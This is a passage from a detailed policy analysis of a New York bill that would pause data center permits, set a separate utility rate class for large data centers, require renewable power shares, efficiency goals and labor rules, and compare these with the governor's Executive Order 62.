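The exemptions from the pause don't apply to the hearing rule. A project already under construction when Hochul signs could get new permits during the pause, but only after 30 days' notice, a hearing, and another three months. If she signed on December 31, 2026, the project could get its first new DEC permit no earlier than the end of April 2027. Read literally, the rule would also require a hearing whenever an operating data center of 20 megawatts or more renewed a permit. Legislators may not have intended that, because the rule refers to the site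 of a "proposed" data center.

### The statewide report

During the pause, DEC would prepare an environmental impact report on data centers across New York. It would consult the Department of Public Service, the Department of Health, NYISO and the Environmental Facilities Corporation, a state body that finances water projects.

The report would cover existing data centers, active proposals and projected growth. DEC would have to report how much electricity the data centers use and where it comes from, how much water they take and how warm it is when they return it, and how much farmland they occupy. The report would also cover greenhouse gases, air and water pollution, electronic waste, public subsidies, and the effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles. DEC would have to include noise levels at regular intervals from each data center's property line out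 to half a mile.

This is a lot of work, especially because the definition of a data center starts at 1 megawatt and Article 31 doesn't require owners to provide any data. DEC would know a good deal about the sites that hold its permits, but probably much less about others.

The new bill's list of subjects to study includes discounted electricity for data centers and the effect on water bills, but not household electricity bills. S9144 would have required studies of how data centers affect electricity rates, the interconnection queue and grid reliability. DEC could add household electricity bills, since the list isn't exhaustive. The sponsors may have thought a study unnecessary because the new bill itself sets rules on electricity costs.

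DEC would have to post a draft, accept public comments for at least 120 days, and hold in-person hearings in at least five of the state's nine economic development regions. The final version would be due within 18 months of the bill becoming law and would have to recommend new laws and regulations where needed.

Those recommendations would not bind anyone. New York law has a stronger tool, the generic environmental impact statement, which agencies can use to decide later projects. In its draft, for example, the Town of Alabama checks Stream's data center against a 2012 generic statement written for a park of high-tech factories, and concludes that the project conforms to it and needs no further environmental review. The first version of S9144 called for a generic statement on data centers (New York State Senate, 2026). The current bill calls for a freestanding report instead. Developers couldn't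 use that report to skip a review of their own projects, but DEC would need some other legal ground for refusing a permit.

### The pause would end before the report is due

Suppose Hochul signs the bill on December 31, 2026. The main dates would then be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | The pause begins. Projects must have commenced construction by this day to be exempt. |
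| September 2, 2027 | Last day to post a draft report if the final version is to be ready when the pause ends. |
| September 30, 2027 | Last day for a company to hold its hearing if it wants a permit on the first possible day. |
| December 31, 2027 | The pause ends, and DEC can issue permits again. |
| March 2, 2028 | Last day to post a draft that still allows 120 days of comment before the final deadline. |
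| June 30, 2028 | The final report is due. |

During the six-month gap that Borrello pointed out in the Senate debate, DEC could issue permits without the final report, and for the first two months it might not even have a draft. DEC seems unlikely to finish by the end of the pause, because it would have to write the draft in about eight months and then publish the final version on the day the comment period closed.

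S9144 had the opposite design. Its pause would have lasted until 90 days after DEC issued new regulations and the PSC issued any orders needed to protect other customers from the costs of data centers. Neither the regulations nor the orders could come sooner than three years after the law took effect, and the amended version required DEC to complete its report before issuing the regulations. The pause, which people called a three-year moratorium, would have lasted at least three years and had no maximum length.

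The main argument for the current bill's fixed end date is that companies and construction workers would know when permits will resume. Under S9144, developers would have waited longer if DEC fell behind, and a governor who disliked data centers could have prolonged the pause by not finishing the rules. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, still objected to a one-year pause. He told Inside Climate News that he worried about lost construction jobs but didn't oppose the rest of the bill.

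The gap might also let few projects through. Most of the large projects in NYISO's queue in May had not completed their system impact study, so few will be ready to build in early 2028. Projects of 50 megawatts or more could still be waiting then, because Hochul's order pauses them until a separate state review is complete.

The argument against the design is that it defeats much of the purpose of pausing. Arguing for a moratorium, Senator Liz Krueger said that "regulators and lawmakers need time to develop comprehensive policy solutions", according to Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*. Under the current bill, DEC would judge the first applications of 2028 by roughly today's environmental standards. Any new regulations the report recommended would come later, and the bill sets no deadline for them. By then, a company with a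 permit could have chosen its site, filled its wetlands and installed its generators.

Extending the pause would also be awkward because it would end before the Legislature returns in January 2028. The regular session usually finishes in June, so legislators would have to vote on an extension by June 2027, probably before seeing a draft, or return for a special session.

Opponents of any moratorium can cite the same dates. Cuddy & Feder ask whether the state could achieve most of the bill's goals administratively, without a pause. They have a point about the report, because DEC could do the same study on the same schedule while it continued to issue permits. The pause adds a year in which fewer projects become irreversible, and that year would be more useful if the findings arrived before it ended. Legislators could fix most of this problem by ending the pause a month or two after the final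 report, with a fixed latest end date in case DEC runs late.

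## Who would pay for power, water and local costs under the bill?

Under the bill, large data centers would pay for the substations, power lines and pipes that utilities build for them, and for any increase in electricity prices that they cause. They would also fund home energy upgrades and public works in the towns where they build. Several states already have similar rules on infrastructure costs. The rule on electricity prices goes further and would be much harder to apply.

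### What a large customer pays now

New York already makes developers pay some grid costs. Under the New York Public Service Commission's "beneficiary pays" principle, new customers pay for grid upgrades that directly benefit them. State regulations also require customers to pay the installation costs of new facilities, including upgrades that the connection studies identify, according to the commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026).

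The developer doesn't get a firm price before committing. According to *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*, by National Grid, an upstate utility, the company does its own study after NYISO's impact study, then gives the developer a list of upgrades with a nonbinding cost estimate. The estimate's stated accuracy is plus 30% to minus 15%, so an upgrade estimated at $200 million could cost $260 million.

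The weak point in the principle is the word "directly". A line from the nearest substation to a data center plainly benefits the data center, but a stronger transmission line fifty miles away also helps other customers, and a utility may spread its cost over all of them. That was reasonable while homes, shops and factories were growing at about the same pace, but if only one group of customers is growing, the others subsidize it. The principle also does not address the price of the electricity itself.

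The PSC has dealt with data centers' effect on electricity prices once, on a small scale. Some upstate municipal utilities receive a fixed amount of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority. When they use it up, they buy more expensive power and recover the cost from all their customers. Cryptocurrency mines and data centers threatened to increase those purchases, so in 2018 the PSC let the utilities put such users in a separate customer class, with protections for other customers.

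### The PSC's own proceeding

The New York Public Service Commission opened Case 26-E-0045 on February 12, 2026, a month after Governor Hochul announced an initiative to make data centers pay their fair share of grid costs. The commission may consider long-term contracts and new charges for data centers, and requirements that they supply their own power or use less when the grid is strained. It is also asking whether large new customers could lower everyone else's rates, which goes further than the bill's aim of keeping them from raising rates.

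The case appears to have produced comments and presentations but no new rates. Groups including the New York State Reliability Council (2026) filed comments in the spring, and the PSC held a technical conference on October 28. DPS staff must publish a whitepaper with recommendations by February 12, 2027, unless the PSC's secretary grants an extension. The public can comment on the whitepaper before the PSC makes a decision.

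On November 16, the environmental law group Earthjustice asked for a second conference, on renewable power. In its release, readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), the group complained that speakers in October had assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040. It also objected that the PSC's draft plan for the environmental review under Hochul's order concentrates on grid connections and neglects energy bills, air, water and noise. New York City filed similar comments.

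The PSC could create a rate class for data centers through this case even if Hochul vetoed the bill, but the bill would require it to create one by a fixed date.

### A separate class for large data centers

Section 3 of the bill would require every electric and gas utility, including municipal ones, to put data centers of 20 megawatts or more in a class of their own. At present, they generally share a class with factories, hospitals and other big customers. In the text that the New York State Senate published, these costs must stay entirely inside the new class:

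- the cost of building, upgrading and running whatever the utility needs to serve large data centers, including administration
- the return that the utility's investors earn on it
- what the PSC, its staff and affected municipalities spend on carrying out these rules
- what the PSC and its staff spend on the host-community program in section 8.

The class must also protect other customers from the risks that data centers create, including increases in fixed monthly charges. Legislators presumably meant only increases that data centers cause, but the wording is loose enough that a consumer group could argue for a freeze on everyone's fixed charges.

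Section 3 would also require the PSC, working with NYISO, to make a yearly adjustment so that large data centers pay for any increase in "commodity prices" after signing that is attributable to them. The commodity is the electricity or gas itself, but the clause also covers transmission fees.

State regulators "may" require a data center to provide insurance, a surety bond, a letter of credit or some other financial guarantee, but they don't have to. The bill also sets no minimum contract length, minimum monthly payment or fee for leaving early. The PSC could add all of these, because the bill's list of terms for the new class is a minimum.

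Section 4 repeats most of this for water. It covers municipal water systems as well as private companies, which would be a big change because the PSC doesn't normally regulate municipal water rates. The water class's importance will depend on the cooling system. The Lansing project's 3,000 gallons a day would hardly require new pipes, but a large site that cools by evaporation might need a bigger treatment plant. The yearly price adjustment also applies to water, though it makes less sense there because most towns don't buy water in a market where a data center could bid up the price.

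### From signing to June 2030

Under Section 5, once Hochul signs the bill, the PSC could not approve any new rate change request from a utility unless it includes the new class and the yearly adjustment. Every utility would have to have both fully in place by June 1, 2030. Best Law Firms gives only the 2030 date, but the condition on rate changes would affect many utilities sooner.

The rule would bind utilities because they regularly need to raise rates. New York's big utilities usually work under rate plans of about three years, so most would have to file a new request before 2030. The rule applies even to utilities that have no large data centers and may never have any, so a village electric department that wanted a small increase would first have to create a rate class for them.

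The bill may have a timing problem, because a utility's rate request must include the yearly adjustment, which the PSC has to design. Read strictly, the bill would block all new rate requests until the PSC had finished. In practice, a major rate case takes about eleven months, so the PSC would have most of a year before the first adjustment came due.

If Hochul signs the bill on December 31, 2026, the pause on permits will end a year later, 29 months before the final deadline for the new class. A data center could connect during that time under the old rates, but it would later move into the new class because section 3 has no exemption for existing data centers.

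### An example with a $200 million connection

In a hypothetical example, a utility with a million customers spends $200 million on substations and lines to serve one data center. It recovers 12% of that each year, or $24 million, to cover depreciation, taxes, upkeep and the return to its investors.

If the utility spreads the cost evenly, each customer pays $24 a year. Real utilities divide costs by class and usage, so a household would usually pay less than a supermarket. Under the bill, the data center's class pays the full $24 million, or about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 100-megawatt data center that runs constantly.

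The bill wouldn't save customers the full $24 in every case, because the current rules already make developers pay for at least some of the equipment. It would help most with shared upgrades, where "directly benefit" is open to argument. Even then, the PSC would have to decide how much of a shared line the utility built for the data center.

Suppose the developer cancels after the utility has spent the whole $200 million. If this was the utility's only large data center, the new class has no customers left to cover the cost. If there are others, a literal reading of the bill would make them pay for the canceled project. Regulators typically let a utility recover such costs through future rates, subject to a review of whether it spent the money prudently, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026). The utility's other customers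 could then pay the $24 a year after all, for equipment that nobody uses.

A guarantee changes this. Virginia will require $1.5 million per megawatt from new large customers of the utility Dominion, with a reduction of up to 70% for those with good credit. For a 100-megawatt data center, the results would be:

| Guarantee | Cost left to recover | Yearly cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $24.00 |
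| Virginia's, with the full credit reduction | $155 million | $18.60 |
| Virginia's, with no reduction | $50 million | $6.00 |
| Full cost | $0 | $0 |

The second row is probably too pessimistic, since a company with excellent credit could pay what it owes without the utility drawing on a guarantee. The risk is greater with a subsidiary whose only asset is the unfinished building. Most of the protection when a project is cancelled would therefore come from the optional part of the bill.

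### Can the PSC measure a price increase that data centers caused?

In the 2018 case, each municipal utility had a fixed amount of cheap power, so it could easily work out how much extra it bought and what that cost. The statewide market has no such baseline, so the PSC would need a model estimate like the one PJM's market monitor made.

Such estimates are difficult because several things can push up prices together. Suppose, in another invented example, that data centers arrive in the same year that an old power plant closes. Either event alone would raise customers' costs by $100 million, but together they raise them by $600 million because the grid runs short. If the PSC removes the data centers from its model, costs fall by $500 million, so it could bill the data centers for that amount. But if it starts from a grid with neither change and adds the data centers first, they account for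 only $100 million. Averaging the two gives $300 million. More data wouldn't settle which answer is right, because the disagreement is about how to divide a joint effect.

New York is likely to face this situation, because NYISO's projected shortage results from both new data centers and the loss of old power plants.

The sums could also be very large. In the earlier invented example, 1,500 megawatts of data centers raised the price of capacity, which cost existing customers $600 million a year. If the data centers had to cover that, they would pay $400,000 per megawatt a year, on top of the $70,000 they already pay for their own capacity. For a site running constantly, the surcharge is about 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A charge that large would give data center owners a reason to hire economists and lawyers to contest the model every year.

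A well-designed adjustment would also reward developers for adding supply, which New York will need. A data center that paid for its own new power plant would push up prices much less, so the adjustment would charge it much less.

The PSC would then have to get the money to the customers whose costs rose. A data center near Buffalo can raise supply costs for customers in Manhattan, who have a different utility. Charging the data center doesn't help those customers unless the PSC also credits their bills. Section 3 mentions no credit, though it's hard to see how data centers could bear the cost without one.

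Federal law may also limit the options. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NYISO's wholesale market, while the state controls retail rates. The state can probably add a surcharge to retail bills, but a data center company could argue that it interferes with federally regulated prices. FERC is also working on large loads, and in June it opened proceedings involving each grid operator it regulates, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

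The PSC could probably produce a usable estimate if it chose a method in advance and kept to it, but it is much less likely to find a figure that covers "all costs", as the bill requires. A simpler rule, such as a fixed surcharge per megawatt in years when capacity is scarce, would seem less precise but be easier to defend.

### What other states have done

Regulators elsewhere have mostly avoided this problem and concentrated on contracts. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission compared the terms:

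| State | Applies from | Contract length | Minimum payment | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana (Indiana Michigan Power) | 70 MW | 12 years, plus up to 5 to build up demand | 90% of contracted demand | February 2025 |
| Ohio (AEP Ohio) | Over 25 MW | Up to 12 years | 85% | July 2025 |
| Virginia (Dominion) | 25 MW | 14 years | 85% for delivery, 60% for generation | November 2025 |
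| Oregon (Portland General Electric) | 20 MW | At least 10 years | The regulator sets it | May 2026 |
| Pennsylvania (model for utilities) | 50 MW | At least 5 years | 80% | Proposal, November 2025 |
| New York's bill | 20 MW | The PSC may set one | The PSC may set one | None yet |

Under a minimum payment, the data center pays for most of the power capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. Virginia's minimum for generation leaves out the cost of capacity from PJM's auctions, the kind of cost New York's yearly adjustment would target.

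The most striking result is in Ohio, where AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centers and reopened only to those that met the new terms. Developers had requested 30,000 megawatts before the utility asked for financial commitments. By February 2026, they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, a drop of 81%. A drop that large suggests that much of the original queue was speculative, although the figures come from the utility, which had proposed the terms, and some developers may have gone to other states. Requiring a minimum payment or guarantee would be a quick way to test how much of New York's queue is speculative too.

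The technology companies opposed Ohio's terms, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the settlement that set Indiana's terms, which include a higher minimum payment. So the industry can apparently accept rules like these.

Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 is the closest match to New York's bill. Both set a 20-megawatt threshold and require utilities to assign data centers the costs of serving them. Samayoa (2026), in *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity*, reports that the utility's data centers had been paying about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid close to 20. Some of that gap is normal, because serving one huge customer takes less local wiring than serving thousands of homes.

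The new rates began on July 8, 2026, and affect about 963,000 customers, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. Data centers pay 29% more on average. Households pay 1.3% less, which saves them about $1.91 a month, according to E&E News' *Oregon regulators hike power rates for data centers*. Under the rates that Moser and Stevens (2026) presented before the final decision, small businesses would also pay less, by 3.7%.

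Oregon's separate class lowered other customers' bills, by about $23 a year for an average household, but New Yorkers are unlikely to see the same saving soon. Oregon already had large data centers that were paying too little, according to its regulator, so moving costs onto them cut other bills immediately. New York has few data centers of that size, so its new class would mainly prevent future increases. Portland General Electric also owns power plants, whose costs the state can divide among customers, whereas New York's utilities buy most of their power in NYISO's market.

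Other states are following. In November, Oregon approved similar rules for a second utility, Pacific Power (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Orders Data Centers to Pay Their Own Power Costs*). New Jersey enacted a separate rate-setting process for data centers in July, according to *Governor Hochul* (readMedia, 2026), another Earthjustice release.

### What host communities would get

Section 8 would make each new large data center, and any existing one that expands by 20 megawatts or more, pay for three kinds of local benefit. Hochul's order has a counterpart in its Community Investment Framework, but the bill lists what the money must buy:

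- Home equipment for residents, such as heat pumps, heat pump water heaters, solar panels and batteries.
- Public works, including broadband, drinking water systems, community-owned renewable energy, transmission, and measures against the data center's own noise and pollution.
- Protection of local water, for instance by using a cooling system that recirculates its water. The data center doesn't have to pay here for harms that the new water rates already address.

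The PSC would decide how much a company owes for the first two. It would weigh the data center's expected electricity and water use against the number of utility customers in the community and how much they use. Residents could state their preferences, but the PSC would make the final decision and would have to give priority to low- and moderate-income households and disadvantaged communities. The water rule would be stricter, because the data center would have to fund every appropriate measure needed to "fully prevent" the harm, with no stated limit on cost.

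The bill gives no dollar figure, so the program is hard for either side to evaluate. Oregon offers a rough comparison. Moser and Stevens describe a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on Portland General Electric's data center customers of 100 megawatts or more, to pay for energy efficiency. At that rate, the 138-megawatt project in Lansing would owe about $12 million a year if it ran at full power. That would be a lot of money for a small town, though Oregon doesn't reserve its fund for the towns that host data centers.

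The PSC would have to open a proceeding on the program within 90 days, or by March 31, 2027, if Hochul signs on December 31. It would have no deadline for finishing the proceeding. Each data center would have to help hold at least one local hearing, at its own expense, and send the PSC independently audited accounts of its fund every year.

A host community is a city, town or village in which a company proposes to put any part of a large data center. A neighboring town would get nothing under this definition, even if the data center stood a few hundred feet from the town's border and residents could hear its fans.

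Section 9 covers Long Island, where the Long Island Power Authority, a public authority, owns most of the electric grid. The authority would have to set up its own program with the same objectives as section 8. But section 9 doesn't mention the rate class, and section 3 covers only electric and gas corporations and municipalities, none of which the authority appears to be. A large data center on Long Island might therefore have to buy heat pumps for its neighbors, while the authority could still spread the cost of the data center's substation among those neighbors.

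## What would the bill require on renewable power, efficiency and labor?

The bill would also impose new requirements on many data centers too small for the pause. A site with a peak demand of 5 megawatts would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030 and 90% from 2040, even if it opened years ago. Anyone building such a site would have to pay wages close to union scale and use American steel. Companies might be able to meet the renewable rule without adding any wind or solar power to the grid, and the bill states no penalty for breaking the rule.

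| Peak demand | Rules that start at this size | Existing data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | Efficiency goals | Covered |
| 5 MW | Renewable shares and on-site renewable generation | Covered |
| 5 MW | Wages, apprenticeships and US-made steel | Covered only if they expand |
| 20 MW | Pause, hearings, rate class and host-community benefits | Covered by the rate class; the rest is mainly for new projects and expansions |

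A bank's own computer center could reach 1 megawatt. It is unclear how many existing sites exceed 5 megawatts, but the number is probably between the dozen or more large data centers that Weiser counts in operation in *Control data center buildout before it controls us* and Borrello's estimate of 120 to 140, which includes many small ones. The bill would probably cover cryptocurrency mines too, because its definition includes computing infrastructure in general.

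### A third, then two thirds, then 90%

Section 7 of the bill would require each data center of 5 megawatts or more to prove every year how much renewable electricity it obtains, "whether through contract or on-site generation". An independent party would check the figures, in a form acceptable to the PSC.

Two published summaries get the details wrong. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact* (Burns, 2026) describes the rule as covering "large" data centers, which in the bill would mean 20 megawatts. Cuddy & Feder give the first period as 2032 to 2034, but in the bill it is 2030 to 2034.

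A 100-megawatt data center that runs at 80% of its peak on average would use 700,800 megawatt-hours a year (100 megawatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours).

| Years | Renewable share | Renewable MWh a year | Other MWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–2034 | One third | 233,600 | 467,200 |
| 2035–2039 | Two thirds | 467,200 | 233,600 |
| 2040 onward | 90% | 630,720 | 70,080 |

A separate rule would require the same data centers to generate as much of their energy on site from renewables as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". It has no start year, so it would apply as soon as Hochul signed the bill. It doesn't mention cost, though a company would presumably argue that an unaffordable system isn't practical.

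On-site generation can't supply much of a large data center's power. Solar panels in New York need roughly 6 acres per megawatt of capacity, which produces about 1,400 megawatt-hours a year. If the Lansing developer covered all 43 acres that its construction would disturb, the panels would produce about 10,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 1% of what the three buildings would use at 80% of their peak. Nearly all the renewable power would have to come through contracts.

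### Nuclear power doesn't count

The bill defines "renewable energy systems" as in section 66-p of the Public Service Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Establishment of a renewable energy program* (2023). The definition includes solar, wind, hydroelectric, geothermal, tidal and wave power, and fuel cells that don't run on fossil fuel. It does not include nuclear power or plants that burn wood or other biomass. The state supports nuclear plants through a separate PSC program of zero-emission credits.

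A data center that bought all its electricity from a nuclear plant would therefore have a renewable share of zero. That is odd for a rule with a climate purpose, because nuclear plants emit no carbon dioxide while running and produce power at night, when data centers still need it. It also fits badly with the state's plans for new reactors. New York's old hydroelectric dams count even though they already serve other customers, so supporters of the narrower definition could not consistently exclude existing reactors for serving other customers too.

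By contrast, the state's own target in Section 66-p requires a "zero emissions" electricity system by 2040, and nuclear power could qualify. The PSC has been slow to define the phrase. Its staff proposed a definition in November 2024, but the agency took no further step over the following year, according to IPPNY's *Comments of Independent Power Producers of New York, Inc* (2026), a filing by the power plant owners' trade association.

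The bill is looser than the state target in one respect, because it would let a data center use fossil fuels for the last 10% of its power. There is a good economic case for stopping at 90%. NYISO's *2025-2044 Outlook Explores Pathways to a Reliable, Cleaner Grid* (2026) reports that a grid with 90% or 95% zero-emission electricity would need significantly less capital than one with 100%. However, that finding covers all zero-emission technologies, a wider group than the bill's renewables.

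### How much renewable power New York has

New York's hydroelectric, solar and wind plants generated 43.1 million megawatt-hours in 2025, based on the federal data in Transanchor's *New York Electricity Generation*. That was about a third of the electricity generated in the state and equal to 29% of the 151 million megawatt-hours of demand that NYISO recorded. Hydropower supplied 60% of the renewable total. In an earlier and lower official count, renewables met 23.2% of customers' demand in 2023, according to RTO Insider's *NY Quantifies Slow Progress Toward Renewables* (2025).

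These figures leave out imports. The Champlain Hudson Power Express, a new line carrying Canadian hydropower, was due to start in 2026 and provide 20% of New York City's electricity, according to Empire Report's *50 Years of Energy Leadership and Planning Continues with New York’s 2025*.

The state is far behind the target set by its 2019 climate law, the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act, of 70% renewable electricity by 2030. The PSC's May 2025 review found a shortfall of 42.1 million megawatt-hours, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). That is nearly as much as all the state's hydroelectric, solar and wind plants produced in 2025. The review recommended three more rounds of state contracts, in 2027, 2028 and 2029, each for about 5.6 million megawatt-hours. Together they would cover 40% of the gap, and plants that win a contract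 in 2029 are unlikely to be running by 2030.

Data centers would add to this demand. If the 1,700 megawatts that NYISO expects by 2036 run at 80% on average, they will use 11.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Two thirds of that is 7.9 million, which is more than all the state's wind farms generated in 2025.

Meanwhile, the state has been relaxing its climate law. The May 2026 budget agreement replaced the target of cutting emissions 40% by 2030 with a target of 60% by 2040, both measured against 1990 levels, according to Ballotpedia (2026). DEC now has until the end of 2028 to issue regulations that were due in 2024, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026). Hochul has argued that the old targets were unrealistic given the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy, according to New York Focus' *State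 Budget Thrashes Landmark Climate Law* (2026). Environmental groups dispute her estimates of what compliance would cost.

The electricity targets may change too. In January, the Coalition for Safe and Reliable Energy asked the PSC to hold a hearing on suspending or modifying them, which section 66-p allows if, for example, the program threatens reliable service. IPPNY supports a hearing, arguing that investors won't rebuild old gas plants if the 2040 target could force the plants to close.

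The bill doesn't let the PSC relax the renewable power requirements for data centers. If the state fell further behind and the PSC relaxed the statewide targets, data centers would still have to meet requirements of two thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Defenders of the bill could say this is fair because data centers add new demand and their owners can afford it. But some existing sites have owners much less wealthy than Google or Amazon, and they would compete for the same limited supply of renewable power.

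### A contract may not add any supply

Electricity from every plant mixes on the grid, so a customer can't receive power from one particular wind farm. Buyers and sellers use certificates instead. A renewable plant earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and whoever holds the certificate can claim that megawatt-hour as their own.

The 100-megawatt data center could meet the 2030 requirement by buying 233,600 certificates a year from wind farms that are already running. The state would have the same amount of renewable power as before, and other customers could no longer claim the share covered by those certificates. The data center would still add 700,800 megawatt-hours of demand a year, which in practice gas plants would often supply. If the company instead paid for a new wind farm of roughly 90 megawatts, the added supply would cover about a third of its consumption.

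New York already has a way to sell such claims. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Offshore Wind Implementation Plan* (2026) lets the state energy authority, NYSERDA, sell certificates from offshore wind farms to voluntary buyers. The income benefits utility customers by reducing what they pay for the program, but the state has already committed to supporting those wind farms. The order doesn't settle whether a data center could use these certificates to meet a legal requirement, because the program is for voluntary buyers.

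More demand for certificates should push up their price and give developers a reason to build. That would be a slow remedy in New York, where the State Comptroller's 2024 audit attributed the delays to transmission limits, cancelled projects and expiring contracts.

The bill doesn't require the renewable plants to be new or to be in New York. It also doesn't specify whether ordinary grid power counts. A data center's operator could argue that 29% of the power it buys from its utility is already renewable, which would leave it about four percentage points short of the 2030 requirement. The PSC could reject that argument when it decides what proof to accept, but its authority to require new plants is less clear.

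The rule is also weak because it counts renewable power by the year. On June 3, solar panels met about 29% of New York's demand during the noon hour, a state record, according to Utility Dive. A data center could use certificates from hours like that to cover its consumption on winter nights. The rule would therefore do little about the shortage NYISO projects from 2033.

Environmental groups want a stricter rule. In *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026), released December 4, Earthjustice applauds Hochul for indicating she will sign the bill, but asks her to require AI data centers to add enough new renewable energy to match their full demand from the day they open. Under the bill, a data center that opened in 2028 would not have to meet a renewable share for two years. Earthjustice expects gas to supply about 80% of the power from projects that bring their own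 generation over the next five years.

### Efficiency goals for sites of 1 megawatt

Section 6 would give NYSERDA a year to set "reasonable energy consumption efficiency goals" for how companies design and run data centers. NYSERDA would work with NYISO, the PSC and the state's Climate Action Council, and review the goals every year. Kelles's Assembly newsletter describes the goals as applying to large data centers, but the bill's text applies them to every data center of 1 megawatt or more.

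The bill doesn't specify a measure of efficiency. A common one divides a site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computers. A site that draws 1.5 megawatts to run 1 megawatt of computers scores 1.5. Better cooling might lower that to 1.2, cutting the site's electricity use by 20%. The measure doesn't account for whether the computers are doing useful work.

The bill names only one method, reusing waste heat. This can work well if there are homes or greenhouses nearby, but a remote data center may have no one to use the heat.

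The goals must also "align with the benchmarks" of the 2019 climate law. This requirement is hard to apply because that law has no benchmark for data centers. Section 66-p mentions a statewide energy-savings goal, but that goal is measured against a forecast for 2025.

Data centers already operating when Hochul signs would have two years to comply, and those that open in the following year would have one. The bill doesn't state when these periods begin. If they began at signing, a data center that opened in 2027 would have to comply by the day the goals were due, so legislators probably meant the periods to begin when NYSERDA sets the goals. The bill gives no compliance period for data centers that open later, which would presumably have to comply as soon as they open.

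### No stated penalty

Neither section 6 nor section 7 includes a fine or any other consequence for a company that misses its target. The PSC's usual power to impose penalties is in the Public Service Law, but the renewable rules would go into the Energy Law and the efficiency goals into the Public Authorities Law, so the PSC might be unable to use that power to enforce them.

The state has some indirect ways to enforce compliance. The PSC could try to make it a condition of service in the new rate class, though that would reach only sites of 20 megawatts or more. The attorney general can also sue businesses that persistently break the law. Large technology companies would probably comply anyway, since they already report their renewable purchases to investors. A small cryptocurrency mine has less to lose by not complying, so a chapter amendment adding a penalty would matter most for companies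 like that.

### Wages, apprenticeships and steel

The labor rules in section 10 are easier to enforce because they use an existing system. The state labor commissioner or, in New York City, the comptroller could investigate violations and issue orders.

Builders of a data center of 5 megawatts or more would have to pay the *prevailing wage*, the hourly pay and benefits that the state sets for each trade in each area. New York normally requires it on public works, and generally takes the rates from local union contracts. A nonunion contractor could do the work if it paid the rate, although Cuddy & Feder describe the requirement as "union labor". The rule would also cover expansions that take a site to 5 megawatts or more, and public works costing at least $1 million that data centers fund for their host communities.

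A project is exempt from the construction wage rule if the developer signs an agreement with a building trades union before hiring starts, and only contractors who accept its terms can work on the site. The agreement would then set the pay. This gives developers a reason to deal with the unions early, but it doesn't exempt them from the rest of section 10:

- They must require apprenticeships, or other training in trades that have none.
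- They must consider programs that prepare local or disadvantaged workers for an apprenticeship, though they don't have to use them.
- Building service workers, such as cleaners and guards, must receive the prevailing wage for their jobs.
- The iron and steel must come from the United States.

Unlike the pause, section 10 has no exemption for projects already under construction. If Hochul signs the bill, a developer halfway through a project could have to pay higher wages for the remaining work, although a court might decide that the rule covers only later contracts.

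The bill's steel rule is stricter than the existing one for renewable projects with public contracts. The New York State Senate's *Requirements for certain renewable energy systems* (2025) sets out almost the same requirement for those projects, but lets an agency waive it if American steel would cost unreasonably more or isn't available. Kelles writes that the bill has limited exceptions under existing law, but section 10 contains no waiver and doesn't refer to the existing one. If American mills couldn't supply a part in time, the developer would have no clear way to ask for permission to import it.

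The building trades object mainly to the pause, while the Business Council of New York State called the bill's mandates "expansive and unworkable" in a memo quoted by Inside Climate News.

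## How does the governor's executive order differ from the bill?

Executive Order No. 62 pauses fewer projects than the bill would, but it could pause them for longer. It applies to projects of 50 megawatts or more, compared with 20 in the bill, and stops only permits that DEC has discretion to refuse. But it has no exemption for projects already under construction, and it lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, however long that takes. Most of the order's other provisions direct state agencies to study or recommend measures that the bill would require.

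### What the order stops

Since July 14, DEC has had to put on hold any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a covered data center, according to Davis Polk. A permit is discretionary if DEC can weigh the project's effects and deny the permit or attach conditions, as it can with a permit to fill a wetland. DEC can still process applications it had determined to be complete before July 14.

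An application is "complete" when it contains what DEC needs for a full review, and DEC can still reject it. Under state rules, if a project needs its own environmental impact statement, the application isn't complete until the lead agency has accepted a draft of that statement. Few early-stage projects are likely to have reached that point by July.

The order covers data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts, so a site equipped for 60 megawatts counts even if it usually draws 40. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) adds that facilities on contiguous sites count as one data center.

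The executive order exempts data centers used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Research includes quantum computing and biomedical work, and the education exemption covers accredited colleges and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions. DLA Piper reports that the bill exempts the same uses, although the Senate's printed text lists only research facilities that a public research institution controls.

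The order's research exemption could be hard to police, because a company that trains AI models could argue it is doing research. The Lansing developer could point to its 2025 application, which describes the project as research-based. Davis Polk advises clients with early-stage projects to check whether an exclusion applies.

### A pause with no end date

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service (DPS) submits a final generic environmental impact statement and a findings statement, which gives the agency's conclusions. The New York Governor's Office's announcement, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of "up to one year". Phillips Lytle pointed out on the day Hochul signed the order that its text contains no such limit. The order's text, not the announcement, binds DEC, so July 14, 2027 is a target that DPS could miss.

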